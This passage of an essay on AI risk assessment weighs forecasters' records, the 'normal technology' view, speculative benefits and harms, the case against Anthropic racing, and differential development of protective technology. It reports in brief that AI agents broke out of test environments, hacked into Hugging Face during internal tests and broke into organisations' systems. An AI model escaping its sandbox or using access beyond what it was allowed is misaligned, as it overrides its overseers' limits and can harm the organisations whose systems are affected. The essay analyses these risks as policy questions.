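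Amodei (2026) makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are different, and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. If so, postponing the work made more sense a few years ago than it does now, when researchers can examine agents that have broken out of their test environments.

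### How forecasters have done

People who assign a low probability to superintelligence are relying on their ability to foresee AI progress, and forecasters' recent record is a reason to be careful with very low probabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

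Todd's forecasts were among the more bullish, but they still underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The forecasts were furthest off on research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

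A single event that a forecaster gave a 7% chance proves little, since such events should happen about one time in fourteen. Repeated errors in the same direction are more informative, but the pattern has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

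Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. These forecasts matter because the second premise is about effects on the world. AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than experts expected, but its effect on the economy has been about what they predicted, so it would be a mistake to raise every forecast about AI by the same amount.

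The record is mainly a warning against extreme confidence. Suppose that a sceptic's argument puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 2%, but that one argument of this sort in five contains a serious mistake, and that without the argument the chance would be 40%. The sceptic's overall credence should then be

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%.

Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The same reasoning should lower the confidence of people who are 98% sure that superintelligence is coming.

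### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the framework itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to any effect on society. Benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so companies, institutions and governments have many chances to shape what happens. Many of the limits on an AI's power come from the permissions people give it and the institutions it has to work through, so it cannot remove those limits just by improving its own design.

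They expect AI to have large effects that nobody predicts, including harmful ones, as earlier powerful technologies such as cars and social media did. So they recommend building resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and adapt, over trying to predict particular disasters. They also decline to plan for what comes after the world they describe. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but not for computers.

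Narayanan and Kapoor point out that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what AI would be like by 2026 was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. This is a problem for the pandemic example, because the guesses that most affect its result, a 90% cut or a doubling of the risk, are about society.

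Their view has a weakness where development and deployment overlap. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face were taking part in internal tests, and no customer had used them. If internal tests count as deployment, then developers deploy every new model long before regulators or the public hear of it, which leaves fewer chances to intervene than the argument suggests. AI that does AI research also works inside the company that built it, so it is not slowed by the time hospitals and law firms take to change how they work.

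Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework holds even if AI improves itself, but they reject scenarios in which it does so very quickly, and risk assessment depends heavily on whether they are right. If the world has decades to adapt to each advance, an assessor can treat AI as one technology among many and revise the estimates as evidence comes in, but if it has only months, the revisions will come too late. Anyone unsure how much time there will be has a reason to prepare for both cases, and the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want would be useful in either.

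### Guesses about benefits and harms

Nobody has seen a superintelligence prevent or cause a catastrophe, but the evidence for the two roles differs. AI agents have already broken into real organisations' systems. AI already offers some smaller protections, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do, but the greatest ones are still predictions, such as Amodei's that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The protective role also depends on several things going right, and a single failure may be enough to cause a disaster.

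An assessor should therefore discount the benefits more heavily, but setting them to zero would bias the estimate as much as accepting them without evidence. How much to discount depends on the decision. A government that cancels its pandemic defences because it expects superintelligence to provide better ones loses a great deal if superintelligence never comes, whereas one that builds defences it turns out not to need wastes some money. Undemonstrated benefits are a poor reason to go without protection now, but they belong in a comparison of what the world might look like in 2100.

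A broader objection is that the harms are speculative too. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides AI risks into observable ones, such as lost jobs, bias and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. He wants governments to concentrate on the first group and regards talk of extinction as a distraction that helps the dominant companies. As evidence, he wrote in November 2025 that no architecture had shown sustained self-improvement and that human researchers had originated every major breakthrough. AI has since taken over a growing share of AI research, which weakens this evidence, although a self-improvement loop that accelerates without more people or hardware has still not appeared.

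The ranking also has an inherent problem, because a catastrophe that can happen only once counts as speculative until it happens. Concentrated power is on El Louadi's list of observable risks and is also one of the main ways superintelligence could do harm, so work on it would address risks in both groups.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, acknowledges that AI has no accident statistics like those for asteroid strikes, but argues that this makes AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". The lack of statistics removes one of the usual grounds for calling a disaster unlikely, although it does not itself make the disaster more likely. A 1% estimate based on a million years of craters is much better supported than one based on an opinion.

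A framework with this many guesses could hide more than it shows if someone published the 3.0% without explaining how they calculated it. The calculation needed a date of arrival, three probabilities and two effects on risk. Other reasonable choices could have given 2% or 5%, and adding a decimal place would have made either figure look measured. It is better to publish the results for each world separately and look for actions that help in several of them. In the table, the 30-year defence removes half a percentage point in every row, so readers can see its benefit without agreeing on the probabilities.

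Amodei (2026) doubts such numbers for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because that chance depends on how carefully people train, test and govern the systems. This is a fair criticism of any estimate that treats the risk as fixed. It is also convenient for the head of a company that builds AI, since it shifts attention from whether to build AI to how to build it.

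### Whether the dual role excuses a race

If superintelligence could either destroy or protect humanity, each developer that considers itself careful has a reason to build it first. Critics accuse Anthropic of following this logic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company went public, the Center for AI Safety and other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says that the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company".

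Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants an international ban, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People who disagree this much about the danger are unlikely to all share one argument against the company, but they can agree that its conduct does not match its warnings.

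Amodei replies that careful developers change how others behave. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

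He also concedes the critics' main point, which is that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that with a careful company in the race, somebody builds superintelligence in 2035. The careful company has a 40% chance of being first, with an 8% risk of catastrophe. If another developer wins, the risk is 11%, reduced from 12% by the careful company's example. The average is

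0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 11% = 9.8%.

Without the careful company, the others might need until 2037. If safety research cut their 12% risk by a tenth in each of the two extra years, it would fall to 9.7%. The benefits of the company's example and care would then only have offset the harm from speeding up development by two years. If it had sped up development by six months instead, its net effect would have been clearly positive. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the company is badly placed to judge because its revenue depends on the answer.

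Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sets off both a race on safety and a race to superintelligence, because others copy its safety practices and its pursuit of superintelligence. He thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't make up for spreading the pursuit of superintelligence. He adds that a company in second place can still set an example. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example is less effective from there.

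In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everybody's life because one could do it more safely than the competition. He says he has no confident answer, but he is sure that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. We can check a developer's behaviour against this standard. If a developer believed it was racing only because others were, we would expect it to press hard for rules that stopped everyone, including itself.

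Anthropic has gone some way towards this. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down, for democratic governments to help coordinate them and for talks with China. In November, he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two whose benefits he described in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

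The dual role does not by itself justify racing. A developer also needs to show that it would run a lower risk than whoever would otherwise be first, and that its presence does not speed up development enough to cancel that advantage. So someone can accept the case for making the dual role central and still sign the statement.

### Protective technology first

The dual role most directly supports the policy of differential development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of the dangerous ones they guard against. Bostrom proposed the principle in 2002. It concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so it does not require deciding whether technology as a whole should go faster or slower.

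Suppose that AI will let amateurs design a dangerous virus in three years, and that systems for catching such designs when somebody orders the DNA will take five. People are then exposed for two years. Delaying all technology by a year would not shorten this gap, since the ability to design the virus would come in year four and the protection in year six. Delaying the dangerous ability by one year and bringing the protection forward by one would close it. Chan and colleagues worry that models capable of advanced biology could arrive before there are good enough safeguards against misuse.

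Governments and companies can change the order by speeding up protective work or delaying dangerous abilities. They can fund protective work, which often lacks a market because everyone benefits from it and nobody wants to pay for it. They can also withhold a dangerous ability from most users while defenders get early access, or slow general progress while safety research continues at full speed. Amodei's "pacing" is an example of slowing general progress, since its stated purpose is to give risk prevention time to catch up. Anthropic's transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety is partly another example, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post counted it among the costlier steps the company was taking.

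Differential development also appeals to people who reject the argument for centrality. Thorstad could support better screening of DNA orders as protection against ordinary laboratories, and the screening would add to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want. It would be useful even if superintelligence never comes.

Sorting technologies into protective and dangerous ones is the hard part. Some defences, such as missile shields, can also help an attacker. Methods that make a model follow instructions reliably are safety research, but they also make the model easier to sell, which helps fund the next model. When a technology cannot be sorted, officials can sometimes control who gets it first. They then have to trust the people they choose and keep the technology from spreading until defenders have prepared, which may take years for hospitals and power grids but only weeks for a software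 company.

Competition also works against the policy, because a company that holds back a dangerous but profitable ability may lose customers to one that does not. Funding protection is easier because a single government or foundation can do it alone, whereas slowing the development of dangerous abilities usually takes rules that bind all the leading developers.
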